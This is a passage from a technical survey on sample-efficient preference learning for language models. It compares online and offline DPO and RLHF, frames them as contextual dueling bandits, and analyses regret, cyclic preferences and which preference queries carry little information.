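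The same experiments show that the gradient does not constrain absolute probability. In every run, the winning responses in the original dataset became less probable during training, and the drop was steepest in the offline runs. The offline policies learned to rank 60–70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while the online policies ranked fewer than half correctly but wrote better responses. Either kind of training can get a ranking right by making both responses unlikely, but in online training the policy soon samples the responses that gained probability, and the oracle judges them.

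The explanation depends partly on the loss and on model size. Tang and colleagues also tried a simpler loss that trains the policy to imitate the winner of each pair. With that loss, shuffled online data did about as well as online training, so coverage seemed to explain the gap. With IPO, shuffled data also came considerably closer to online training on two of three tasks as policies grew to as many as 11 billion parameters, though ordinary offline data caught up more slowly.

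Later work, including the Llama experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, supports the main finding. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) also find that on-policy DPO beats off-policy DPO. They explain this with a simplified model in which a large enough batch moves the policy closer to the target, which makes the next batch more informative about the target. But Tang and colleagues cite concurrent work in which online training had no clear benefit when the highest-reward responses were already well represented in the offline data.

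### When the two methods are the same

Idealised forms of online DPO and online RLHF produce the same policy. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves this for "greedy" versions, which optimise the current reward estimate under the KL penalty and add no incentive to explore.

Greedy online RLHF draws two responses from the current policy, adds the verdict to all earlier ones, and refits the reward model on the whole collection. It then computes the exact optimal policy $\pi_R$ for the fitted reward $R$, always relative to the original reference policy. Greedy online DPO uses the same collection but searches directly among the policies $\pi_R$ that the reward class can produce. The implicit reward of $\pi_R$ is $R$ minus a constant for each prompt, and the constant cancels in every comparison. Hence

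$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi_R)=\mathcal{L}_R(R)$$

on any set of comparisons, and the best policy for one loss corresponds to the best reward for the other. If both methods break ties in the same way, they have the same policy after the first verdict, so they draw the next pair from the same distribution. With the same random draws, the two runs never diverge.

Suppose that, for a single prompt, the reference policy gives responses A and B equal probability, and A wins seven comparisons out of ten. RLHF fits a reward gap of $\log(7/3)\approx0.85$. At $\beta=0.5$, the optimal policy for that reward gives A a probability of 0.845. DPO trains the policy so that its implicit reward predicts a 70% win rate for A, and the resulting policy also gives A a probability of 0.845.

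Kang uses the equivalence to extend a regret guarantee from RLHF to DPO. He also plots simulated results for both, but the DPO curves reuse the RLHF runs, so they necessarily match and are not separate evidence. He limits the claim to exact optimisation over matching classes, and neural networks trained with a few gradient steps meet neither condition.

### What a reward model changes in practice

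The idealised methods refit to all earlier labels in every round. Practical versions of online DPO differ in how much they reuse labels. Dong and colleagues' iterative recipe trained on all pairs collected so far, the algorithm that Kim and colleagues analyse fits each round to the newest batch alone, and Guo and colleagues use each pair for one step. The online RLHF algorithm of Asghari and colleagues also trains on each label only once, but its reward model stores information from that label and is used in every later policy update. Online DPO has to store the same information in the policy, where later updates to the same parameters may weaken it.

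The two updates themselves are closer than they look. Take a pair $y_1,y_2$ with gradients $g_1,g_2$, and let $p^*$ be the true probability that $y_1$ wins and $q=\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_2))$ the probability that the policy's implicit reward predicts. Averaged over the oracle's random verdict, the DPO step is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta]=\beta\,(p^*-q)\,(g_1-g_2).$$

Without the affirmative nudge and the KL term, Asghari and colleagues' update for the same pair is $(p_\phi-\tfrac12)(g_1-g_2)$, where $p_\phi$ is the reward model's estimate of $p^*$. At the start of training $q=\tfrac12$, so the two updates have the same form apart from the factor $\beta$.

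Updates based on the oracle's verdicts are noisier than updates based on a reward model. Suppose the oracle prefers $y_1$ with probability $p^*=0.73$. The first DPO step has size $+0.5\beta$ when the oracle picks $y_1$ and $-0.5\beta$ when it picks $y_2$, so the step averages $+0.23\beta$ but goes the wrong way 27% of the time. An accurate reward model gives $+0.23\beta$ every time, because it has already averaged over many related verdicts. If the reward model is wrong about a pair, however, it repeats the same error every time.

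Asghari and colleagues' reward model also scores pairs that the oracle hasn't labeled. A DPO policy has an implicit reward, so it could label extra pairs itself, but this wouldn't help. If the policy samples labels from its own predicted probabilities, $q$ replaces $p^*$ in the formula and the average step is zero. If it always labels the response with the higher implicit reward as the winner, training only reinforces its existing ranking.

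That ranking may also be poor. Tang and colleagues found that none of their policies, online or offline, ranked its own responses significantly better than chance. Their separate preference models were more accurate than policies of the same size, but they had the advantage of reading both responses together, whereas a policy scores each one separately. The preference models became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the data they were trained on.

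In a four-way test on summarisation, Guo and colleagues' raters preferred online DPO in 58% of cases, offline DPO in 7%, RLHF in 6% and a version of RLHF with AI labels in 3%. But the reward models in both RLHF versions stayed fixed while the policy changed, so only online DPO received new labels for the responses it was producing. In a closer comparison, online DPO took its labels from the fixed reward model used in the AI-label version of RLHF. It still beat that version, which suggests that the DPO update itself worked better in this setting. Online DPO with the fixed reward model lost more than 70% of the time to online DPO with the large language model as judge.

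Asghari and colleagues kept the reward model up to date and got the opposite result: their online RLHF clearly beat the best method they found without a reward model. This comparison is more relevant for counting queries, since both methods received fresh labels and the plot shows performance against the number of labels. But the paper doesn't describe the methods it tried without a reward model, so a reader can't tell whether a well-tuned online DPO was among them. The team developed its algorithms by trial and error, and the successful one includes the nudge that prevents collapse. The test also used a single starting model. Its simulated oracle is itself a reward model, which should be the easiest kind of judge for another reward model to imitate, so the advantage might be smaller with human labels.

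### Which pairs reach the oracle

Both methods choose what to compare in the same way. Online DPO draws two responses from the policy, and Asghari and colleagues' random choice of two from sixteen gives a pair with the same distribution. In either case, the chance that a query compares two particular responses $y$ and $y'$ is

$$2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y'\mid x).$$

In this expression, the responses the oracle compares depend only on what the model already tends to write, not on how uncertain the verdict is or how much the policy could gain from it. Zhao and colleagues use the term "policy reshaping" for this kind of improvement when it occurs among responses a model can already reach, and they distinguish it from training that makes new kinds of response reachable.

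A rare response can still become common. If it appears and wins, the update usually makes it more likely, and later batches include it more often, so the process starts slowly and then speeds up. Sampling at a temperature below 1 makes the start even slower. For example, if a token has a 1% probability against a single alternative at temperature 1, it is sampled only 0.6% of the time at temperature 0.9.

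Suppose the policy explains why the sky is blue in textbook language 98% of the time and with an everyday analogy 2% of the time, and the oracle prefers the analogy. About 4% of queries on this prompt will compare the two styles, and nearly all the rest will compare one textbook answer with another. If the analogy appears in only 0.1% of responses, only about one query in 500 will compare the two styles.

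## The contextual dueling bandit, and how it covers both methods

The problem of choosing what to compare is older than language-model training. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) describes a search system that has several built-in ways of ranking documents and must find the one that suits a new customer best. The customer's staff don't score rankings, but the system can mix the results of two rankings on one page and see which ranking's results get more clicks. Each such comparison is a duel between two options.

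In an ordinary bandit problem, a learner picks one option in each round and observes only that option's reward. In a dueling bandit problem, it picks two options and observes only which one won. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) extended this to cases where the best option depends on a context, such as who is searching and for what. This also applies to language models, where the best response depends on the prompt.

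### One round of the problem

A contextual dueling bandit consists of a set of contexts, a set of actions and a preference oracle. The oracle is a function $P^*(y\succ y'\mid x)$, unknown to the learner, that gives the probability that action $y$ beats action $y'$ in context $x$. The probabilities of the two possible verdicts add up to 1, so an action has probability 1/2 of beating itself. Each round $t$ has four steps.

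1. A context $x_t$ arrives from a fixed distribution $\rho$, which the learner does not control.
2. The learner chooses two actions, $y_t$ and $y'_t$, using the context and everything it saw in earlier rounds.
3. The oracle returns one bit $z_t$, which is 1 with probability $P^*(y_t\succ y'_t\mid x_t)$ and 0 otherwise.
4. The learner adds $(x_t,y_t,y'_t,z_t)$ to its history $\mathcal D_t$ and updates itself however it likes.

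Each duel gives the learner only one bit of feedback, so after 100 duels between two evenly matched actions, its estimate of their win rate still has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The learner also learns nothing about other pairs unless it makes an assumption that links them, as the Bradley-Terry model does.

Dudík and colleagues let preferences vary from round to round, even for the same context. Two users who type the same request can therefore want different things, and $P^*$ is an average over users.

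### Why the best policy can be a mixture

When actions have rewards, the best action is the one with the highest reward. A dueling bandit provides only comparisons, so the natural candidate is a Condorcet winner, an action that beats every other action, though one may not exist.

Suppose three equal groups of users want to know why the sky is blue, and the model can give a textbook account (A), an everyday analogy (B) or a one-line answer (C). One group ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Each user's ranking is consistent, but a randomly chosen user prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 2/3. So if the model always gives the same response, there is another that two-thirds of users prefer.

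A policy that picks each response with probability 1/3 has no such weakness. Its chance of beating A is

$$\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac12,$$

where the three terms are for the times it picks A, B and C. The same holds against B and C. Any other mixture loses to something. If the policy gave A half the time and the others a quarter each, a rival that always gave C would win 54% of the time.

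Dudík and colleagues call a policy of this kind a von Neumann winner. To define it, let

$$P^*(\pi\succ\pi')=\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x),\;y'\sim\pi'(\cdot\mid x)}\big[P^*(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]$$

be the chance that policy $\pi$ beats policy $\pi'$ on a random prompt. A von Neumann winner $\pi^*$ satisfies $P^*(\pi^*\succ\pi')\ge\tfrac12$ for every rival $\pi'$. One always exists as long as the learner may randomise. The proof treats a duel between policies as a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The rules are the same for both players, so neither can guarantee more than an even chance, and von Neumann's minimax theorem says that some randomised strategy does guarantee an even chance.

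In search, this complication is common but usually mild. Dudík and colleagues simulated users' clicks on rankings from a public dataset and found that the chance of a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as they added rankings. In over a million sampled problems, though, no von Neumann winner mixed more than five rankings, and the vast majority used only one or three.

The Bradley-Terry model rules out preference cycles, so a policy needs only one highest-reward response for each prompt. Liu and colleagues assume this model and restate the goal as maximising the average reward $J(\pi)=\mathbb E[r^*(x,y)]$. The two goals are equivalent if the policy can give the best response to every prompt, but otherwise they can lead to different policies. Suppose one policy's responses have reward 3 on every prompt, while another's have reward 20 on one prompt in five and 0 on the rest. The second policy has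 the higher average reward, 4 against 3, but the first wins 76% of comparisons.

### Two measures of regret

Regret is the shortfall of the learner's chosen actions compared with the best action $y^*$. With comparisons, the direct measure uses the chance that the best action would have beaten each of the two chosen ones. This is the preference regret:

$$R^{\text{pref}}_t=P^*(y^*_t\succ y_t\mid x_t)+P^*(y^*_t\succ y'_t\mid x_t)-1.$$

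If rewards exist, one can instead compare the best reward with the average of the two chosen ones. This is the reward regret:

$$R^{\text{rew}}_t=r^*(x_t,y^*_t)-\tfrac12\big(r^*(x_t,y_t)+r^*(x_t,y'_t)\big).$$

Suppose the learner has three responses with rewards 2, 1 and 0, and compares the two worse ones. The best response would beat them with probabilities $\sigma(1)=0.73$ and $\sigma(2)=0.88$, so the preference regret is $0.73+0.88-1=0.61$. The reward regret is $2-0.5=1.5$.

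The example shows that the reward and preference formulas measure different things, although Liu and colleagues present the first as the second rewritten under the Bradley-Terry model. For small reward gaps, the preference regret is about half the reward regret. For large gaps, it levels off and never exceeds 1, while the reward regret keeps growing. The two can also rank pairs in opposite orders. A pair with one perfect response and one that falls short by 6 has a preference regret of 0.50 and a reward regret of 3. A pair in which both responses fall short by 2 has a higher preference regret, 0.76, but a lower reward regret, 2.

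Other definitions count only one of the two responses. Yue and colleagues define a "weak" regret that counts only the better one, which gives 0.23 in the three-response example. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, count only the reward shortfall of the first response, reasoning that a user ends up with only one of the responses offered. Regret bounds from papers that use different definitions are therefore not directly comparable.

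A learner can have low regret without learning anything. If it plays the best response against itself, both regrets are zero, and the verdict is a fair coin flip whatever the rewards are. Yue and colleagues' algorithm does this by design. After finding the option it estimates to be best, it duels that option with itself in every remaining round. This is sensible for a search engine if the only goal is to show good results, but in DPO training each such duel would use up a query and produce a gradient of zero.

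### Serving users or buying labels

Whether regret matters at all depends on who sees the responses. Dudík and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both separate two goals.

One goal is to serve users well while learning from them. Every response counts because somebody has to read it, so the aim is to keep total regret $\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_t$ low over all $T$ rounds. For example, a chatbot that sometimes shows two answers and asks which is better has to balance exploration (trying responses that may be bad) against exploitation (giving responses it already estimates to be good).

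The other goal is to get the best possible policy from a given number of paid labels. Success is measured by the final policy's shortfall, $J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)$, after $N$ queries. Regret during collection doesn't matter, because annotators don't mind reading a bad response. Bandit researchers call this goal best-arm identification, where an "arm" is one of the slot machine's levers.

A good strategy for one goal can be poor for the other. Yue and colleagues note that the most efficient known methods for finding the best item from noisy comparisons do badly on regret, because they compare items far from the best too often. Liu and colleagues likewise found in their experiments that the rule with the best responses during training did not produce the best final model.

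The regret bounds of Dudík and colleagues give a rough idea of how much regret is added by keeping exploration separate. One of their approaches compares random pairs for a while, works out a policy, and uses it for the remaining rounds. The bound on its total regret grows as $T^{2/3}$. Another approach runs two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm against each other, with each copy treating a win as its reward, and its bound grows as $T^{1/2}$. Over a million rounds, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $T^{1/2}$ is 1,000, leaving out the other factors in the bounds. But the second approach needs memory proportional to the number of candidate policies, which makes it impractical for large sets.

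For online RLHF and online DPO in their standard forms, the two goals are tied together. Both responses come from the current policy $\pi_t$, so the expected reward regret of a query is

$$\mathbb E\big[R^{\text{rew}}_t\big]=J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t),$$

which is exactly the current policy's own shortfall. The responses that the oracle sees are, on average, as good as the policy. This suits a service with real users. A developer who pays for labels gains nothing from it and could afford to compare much worse responses if the answers were more useful.

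In most experiments on the two methods, the cost comes from labels, so the relevant goal is the best final policy for the fewest queries. Some formulations include this goal more directly. Ji and colleagues let the learner see a prompt, choose a pair and then decide whether to query the oracle, and they count queries separately from regret. In *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023) let the learner choose the prompt as well as the pair. They judge the final policy by its shortfall on the prompt where it does worst, which is stricter than using the average.

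### How the bandit covers RLHF and DPO

Mehta et al. and Ji et al. had already framed preference training as a contextual dueling bandit when Liu et al. published their version in November 2024. Liu et al. use the framing more broadly, to classify existing methods. They claim in their abstract that it subsumes online RLHF and online DPO, and in their introduction that it "almost subsumes" all existing alignment methods for language models.

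The argument has four premises.

- Prompts are contexts. This holds if the developer draws prompts from a fixed pool, whatever the model wrote in earlier rounds.
- Responses are actions. The model writes a response token by token, but the oracle judges only the finished text, so a whole response counts as one action.
- The preference oracle is the environment. It receives a prompt and two responses and returns one noisy bit.
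- An alignment method is a rule for choosing pairs plus a rule for learning from the answers.

The fourth premise does most of the work. Write the pair rule as a distribution $q_t(y,y'\mid x_t,\mathcal D_{t-1})$ over pairs, which may depend on the prompt and on all earlier verdicts. The learning rule turns the history $\mathcal D_t$ into a new policy $\pi_{t+1}$. Online DPO has the pair rule

$$q_t(y,y'\mid x_t,\mathcal D_{t-1})=\pi_t(y\mid x_t)\,\pi_t(y'\mid x_t),$$

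and its learning rule is a gradient step on the DPO loss. Online RLHF has the same pair rule. Its learning rule updates a reward model and then updates the policy with the reward model's scores.

In Asghari and colleagues' algorithm, the reward model scores many responses that the oracle never compares. This still fits the bandit formulation, which doesn't limit what a learner computes between queries. The reward model is part of the learner, even though it scores responses much as an oracle might. In their experiments, the oracle is a second, separate reward model, and only calls to the oracle count as queries.

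Liu and colleagues point out that the word "policy" can also cause confusion. In bandit theory, it can mean everything the learner does, including its use of a reward model, while in work on language models it usually means only the model that writes the responses.

Both methods are therefore strategies for the same problem, but they use different learning rules. In reinforcement learning terms, RLHF is model-based because it learns a model of the environment's rewards and trains the policy against it. DPO resembles a model-free method because it adjusts the policy directly from the outcomes of its actions.

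The offline methods also fit this framework, as strategies that choose pairs without using the history. The table compares the main families by when they query the oracle, how they choose pairs and what they learn.

| Method | When it queries the oracle | How it chooses a pair | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Before training | Two samples from the reference policy | A reward model, then a policy |
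| Offline DPO | Before training | Two samples from the reference policy | A policy |
| Online RLHF | At every update | Two samples from the current policy | A reward model and a policy |
| Online DPO | At every update | Two samples from the current policy | A policy |
| Exploring methods with a fixed generator | Throughout training | The most useful pair among responses from a policy that never changes | A reward model that estimates its own uncertainty |
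| Exploring methods with a learning generator | At every update or in a few rounds | By estimated uncertainty or reward gap, or by sampling from a policy trained to favour untested responses | A policy, sometimes with a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty |

The rows are simplified, and some methods fall between them. For example, Dong and colleagues chose their pairs deliberately, but based on the size of the reward gap rather than how informative the preference label would be.

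### The two properties

Liu and colleagues use the bandit formulation to derive two properties that they consider key to sample efficiency, and they judge earlier methods by these properties. The first is online interaction, in which the learner acts with its latest policy and immediately uses the result to improve it. The second is active exploration, in which the learner chooses actions to gain the experience that would most improve the policy.

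Offline RLHF and offline DPO have neither property, and their online versions have only online interaction. Methods that explore with a fixed policy choose their pairs actively, but they can compare only responses that the policy can generate. Liu and colleagues' method is designed to have both properties. It is based on Thompson sampling, which picks a plausible reward function at random and then chooses a response that scores well under it.

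The bandit problem motivates these properties but doesn't prove that a learner needs them. It allows any pair rule, including a passive one, and whether a passive rule wastes queries depends on the prompts, the reference policy and the rewards. The definition of active exploration is an ideal. Practical methods can't calculate which pair would improve the policy most, so they use a substitute, such as the uncertainty of a reward model.

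Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* and conclude that online feedback alone does not guarantee efficient exploration.

### Where the formulation needs extending

Liu and colleagues make the KL penalty part of the learning rule, not the bandit's goal. They add it to correct for errors in the learned reward on unfamiliar responses. But many developers want the penalty in the goal itself, because they want a model that stays close to the reference policy. Their goal then has a different solution from the bandit's.

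In the earlier example, where the better answer's reward is 1 higher than the dull answer's, the bandit's best policy always gives the better answer. With $\beta=1$, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective gives the better answer only 40% of the time. A learner that solved the RLHF problem perfectly would therefore have an expected reward regret of about 0.6 per query, however many queries it made, which adds up to about 600 over 1,000 queries.

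To fix this, we can include the penalty in the goal and measure regret against the best penalised policy. The round stays the same, but different strategies work well, so a guarantee for the original goal doesn't automatically hold for the new one. Liu and colleagues don't make this change in their experiments. They train with losses that include a reference policy, but they report win rates, which don't measure how far the trained policy is from the reference.

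Batches need a smaller adjustment. In the formal problem, the learner can use each answer to choose the next pair. In practice, Guo and colleagues sent 128 queries per update. Liu and colleagues did the same, although their algorithm is written for one query at a time. Mehta and colleagues explain that labelling and training on single examples would be highly inefficient for a neural network. At that batch size, a budget of 50,000 queries allows about 390 updates.

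We can include batches by letting the learner choose $B$ pairs in each round and see all $B$ answers together. Offline collection is then the extreme case in which one batch contains the whole budget. The effect of batching depends on the pair rule. Lanchantin and colleagues' results suggest that passive sampling loses little. A learner that picks the most uncertain pairs can lose more, because a whole batch may test the same uncertainty. For example, if the learner is uncertain whether the oracle prefers responses with analogies, all 128 pairs in a batch might test that, when a few dozen would have been enough. Such a learner needs an additional rule to keep the pairs in each batch varied.

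Cycles in preferences are more of a problem for RLHF and DPO than for the contextual dueling bandit. Dudík and colleagues designed the von Neumann winner to handle cycles, but RLHF and DPO usually assume Bradley-Terry, which rules them out. In the example with three groups of users, if the oracle compares each of the three pairs equally often, the reward model that best fits the verdicts gives A, B and C the same score, so RLHF leaves the policy where it started. If the reference policy gave the textbook account 80% of the time and the other two answers 10% each, RLHF would not change it, even though a policy that always gave the one-line answer would beat it 62% of the time.

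An extension from earlier work, which Nan and colleagues adopt, deals with cycles and the KL penalty together. It treats training as a game between two policies with the payoff

$$J_\beta(\pi_1,\pi_2)=P^*(\pi_1\succ\pi_2)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The first player chooses a policy to raise this payoff and the second chooses one to lower it, so each tries to win comparisons without straying far from the reference policy. The game has a single equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy. If $\beta$ were zero, an equilibrium policy would be a von Neumann winner. Nan and colleagues score a policy by how much an ideal opponent could gain against it. The oracle and the queries are the same as before, but no single reward function explains the verdicts, so the standard DPO loss no longer fits and the learner needs a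 different learning rule.

The contextual dueling bandit fits conversations with several turns least well. A bandit round ends when the oracle compares two responses, and the next context doesn't depend on what the learner did. In a conversation, each response affects what the user writes next. Suppose a user asks for help with a broken script. An oracle that judges only that turn may prefer a quick guess at the fault to a clarifying question, even if the question leads to a working script two turns later.

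A multi-turn conversation still fits the bandit setting if the whole conversation is treated as a single action. A person or simulated user must then take part in both conversations being compared, and the learner gets only one bit of feedback on everything the model wrote. Alternatively, each turn can be a separate action, with each response changing the next context. Liu and colleagues describe the contextual dueling bandit as preference-based reinforcement learning with a single step. With more steps, it becomes the general preference-based reinforcement learning problem, which is no longer a bandit and needs its own theory of exploration.

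### What follows from the shared formulation

For single-turn training with a Bradley-Terry oracle, online RLHF and online DPO are both strategies for the contextual dueling bandit. But the definition of a strategy is broad enough to include a learner that compares the same two responses to every prompt forever, so fitting the formulation is no evidence that a method learns well.

The guarantees of bandit theory don't transfer with the formulation either. Dudík and colleagues prove that comparing pairs uniformly at random finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of a von Neumann winner after a number of queries that grows as

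$$\frac{K^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta},$$

where $K$ is the number of actions, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. This is useful for a search engine with a few dozen rankings. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, however, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens.

Ji and colleagues remove $K$ by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and response. The bound on their algorithm's queries then grows as $d^2/\Delta^2$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between the best reward and any lower one. That gap could be tiny for language, where two responses may differ by a comma, and halving it quadruples the bound. Their algorithm favours uncertain responses and queries only when its uncertainty is high. Standard online DPO does neither, so the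 bound does not apply to it.

The formulation is useful because it separates parts of a method that experiments often change together. A researcher can take two methods that use the same prompts, oracle and learning rule but different pair rules, and compare how many queries each needs to reach the same quality. Older comparisons often lack this control. In Guo and colleagues' four-way test, for example, only online DPO received new labels.

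Online RLHF and online DPO choose response pairs by the same rule, so any difference in the number of queries they need must come from their learning rules, including how those rules change the policy that generates the next pair. A better learning rule can extract more information from each preference label, but both methods would still query whatever pairs the current policy generates.

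## How a comparison can be wasted

A preference query is wasted if its answer would barely change the final policy, whichever response wins. This happens mainly in four cases: the two responses are nearly identical, the winner is already predictable, the policy never generates the responses worth testing, or the prompt is uninformative.

Whether a query is wasted also depends on the labels the learner already has. Asghari and colleagues point out that the expected value of comparing a given pair changes as labels accumulate. A comparison that could settle an important question early in training can be useless 10,000 queries later.

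### Near-duplicates

In one of Asghari and colleagues' prompts, the task is to classify a comment about getting water from foods such as lettuce and cucumber as positive or negative. The policy generated sixteen answers, including "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." Both give the same classification, so comparing them could reveal little more than a preference for shorter answers. Another pair was "positive" and "Neutral." Here the oracle has to choose between two readings of the comment, and its choice affects how the model should classify similar comments.

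Asghari and colleagues found these pairs by estimating how uncertain the reward model was about each possible comparison, then taking the least and most uncertain. They chose simple, extreme examples, so these don't show how common near-duplicates are.

Short answers make equivalent responses likely. Suppose the policy classifies the comment as positive 95% of the time, in various wordings, and as neutral 5% of the time. Only 9.5% of its pairs then compare different classifications. Filtering out exact copies is easy, and Aouad and colleagues did so when they built their dataset, but that filter would keep a pair such as "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

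Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give a formula that shows why such pairs are uninformative. They treat the reward as a weighted sum of features, which in practice are the inputs to the reward model's last layer. Let $d$ be the difference between the two responses' feature vectors and $p$ the probability that the first response wins. The Fisher information in one label, which measures how much the label narrows the estimate of the weights, is

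$$\mathcal I = p(1-p)\,d\,d^{\top}.$$

When two responses are nearly identical, their feature difference $d$ is close to zero, so comparing them gives little information. Making $d$ ten times smaller makes the information about a hundred times smaller.

### Foregone conclusions

The other factor in the formula, $p(1-p)$, is the information that a Bradley-Terry label provides about the reward gap $\Delta$ itself. With $z=1$ for a win by the first response and $z=0$ for a loss, the log-probability of the label is $z\log\sigma(\Delta)+(1-z)\log(1-\sigma(\Delta))$. Its derivative with respect to $\Delta$ is $z-p$, and the Fisher information is the average square of that derivative:

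$$\mathcal I(\Delta)=\mathbb E\big[(z-p)^2\big]=p(1-p).$$

This is largest when the responses are equally good and falls quickly as the gap grows. The last column of the table gives the approximate number of labels needed to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.5.

| Reward gap | Chance that the better response wins | Information per label | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.25 | 16 |
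| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.045 | 89 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 602 |

A label at a gap of 5 therefore carries about 1/38 as much information as one at a gap of 0. Shen and colleagues compare such a query to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives an error bound for reward models with the same factor, $p(1-p)$, in the denominator, and concludes that developers should compare responses with fairly similar rewards. If a reward model's predicted win probability is off by a tenth of a percentage point, its estimate of the reward gap between two responses is off by about 0.004 when the true gap is 0, but by about 0.15 when the true gap is 5.

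Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, attribute to this effect the exponential growth, in earlier guarantees for online RLHF, of the number of queries with the range of possible rewards. They argue that some methods make the problem worse by drawing one response from the current policy and the other from a weaker one, such as the reference policy. For example, two responses with rewards 5 and 6 beat a response with reward 0 in 99.3% and 99.8% of comparisons, so they are hard to tell apart. If the oracle compares them directly, the response with reward 6 wins 73% of the time.

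In their standard forms, online RLHF and online DPO draw both responses from the current policy, so they avoid this mismatch. They can still produce lopsided pairs, especially on questions with a single correct answer, where one response may be right and the other wrong.

But a lopsided pair is not necessarily a wasted query. The information formula concerns the size of the gap, and a learner may not yet know which response is better. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives a lower bound on the number of labels needed to find out. If the gap is known to be either $\delta$ or $-\delta$ and the learner may be wrong with probability at most $\alpha$, it needs at least

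$$n\ge\frac{2(1-2\alpha)^2}{\delta\tanh(\delta/2)}$$

labels. With $\alpha=0.05$, this means at least 324 labels at a gap of 0.1, while at a gap of 5 a single label is enough. A large gap is therefore hard to measure but easy to detect, and the query becomes wasteful once the learner can predict the winner.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) uses this distinction to choose queries. Suppose a learner is confident that one pair's reward gap is between 2 and 8 and another's is between -0.5 and 0.5. The first gap is more uncertain, but that pair's winner is already clear. If the goal is to predict winners, the second pair is better to query.

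The exact size of a large gap rarely affects the policy much either. With $\beta=1$ and two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, the optimal policy gives the better one a probability of 99.3% at a gap of 5 and 99.8% at a gap of 6.

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, give a rough idea of how common large gaps are. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to score pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset. About 7,500 pairs had a gap of less than 1, 6,500 had a gap between 1 and 3, and 3,300 (19% of the total) had a larger gap. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry scale, a label for any pair in the last group provides less than a fifth of the maximum information. These pairs came from a fixed dataset, but the proportion with large gaps could be quite different for responses from a current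 policy.

### A coin flip that the learner can predict

The information formula peaks at $p=0.5$, where the result of a query is a coin flip. Whether such a query is the best choice depends on why its result is unpredictable.

Suppose two explanations of why the sky is blue are equally good, and the learner already knows this from many similar comparisons. The oracle picks one at random, so its verdict is unpredictable but teaches the learner nothing. The unpredictability comes from oracle randomness, which remains however much data the learner collects. More data reduces only epistemic uncertainty, which is the learner's own uncertainty about the rewards.

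Both affect the value of a query. Suppose the learner's uncertainty about the reward gap is small and has variance $\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)$. A formula that Xing derives then gives the expected information from one label as approximately

$$\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta).$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ measures how sensitive the label is to the gap, and the variance measures how uncertain the learner still is about the gap. The factor is at its maximum but the variance is zero when the learner already knows that $p = 1/2$.

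Two learners can also have different reasons for predicting a 50% chance that the first response wins. One is certain that the responses are equally good. The other thinks the first response wins either 95% or 5% of the time and considers both equally likely. For both learners, the verdict has one bit of entropy, the maximum for a two-way result. The first learner gains no information from it, because all of that entropy comes from the oracle's own randomness. The second gains 0.71 bits, because the oracle's randomness accounts for only 0.29 bits.

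Shen and colleagues describe a simple selection rule that queries the pairs with predicted win probabilities closest to 50%. The rule doesn't distinguish a learner that is unsure which response is better from one that knows the two are tied, so it may keep querying ties that earlier labels have already established. Liu and colleagues instead measure how much the predicted probability varies across plausible reward models, which is zero for a known tie.

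In online DPO, a predictable coin flip also adds noise, because each verdict still moves the policy even though the average update is zero.

Human annotators can also split evenly because they failed to notice an important difference. Xing models this with an attention multiplier $b$, so that the probability of a win is $\sigma(b\Delta)$ and the information about the reward gap $\Delta$ is $b^2p(1-p)$. For example, a subtle bug might make one program's reward 2 lower than another's. With full attention, annotators would prefer the correct program 88% of the time. With $b=0.1$, they prefer it only 55% of the time, and each label provides about 1% of the information that a fully attentive annotator would provide at a near tie.

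The labels alone can't distinguish this case from two programs of nearly equal quality. More labels would give a more precise estimate of $b\Delta$, but they wouldn't separate $b$ from $\Delta$. Choosing better pairs doesn't solve this unless it also changes how carefully people examine them.

In an existing perceptual experiment, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Xing finds that sensitivity, or how strongly a person's choices depended on the true difference, varied by a factor of six between participants. For nearly equal options, that would mean a 36-fold difference in information per label. Judging a bar's angle is quite different from judging a language model's response, though, and part of the variation may reflect eyesight or effort.

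### Good responses that the policy rarely writes

Some queries are wasted because the policy doesn't produce the responses that would be most useful to compare. If a response has probability $\varepsilon$, the chance that it appears in a pair is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^2\approx2\varepsilon.$$

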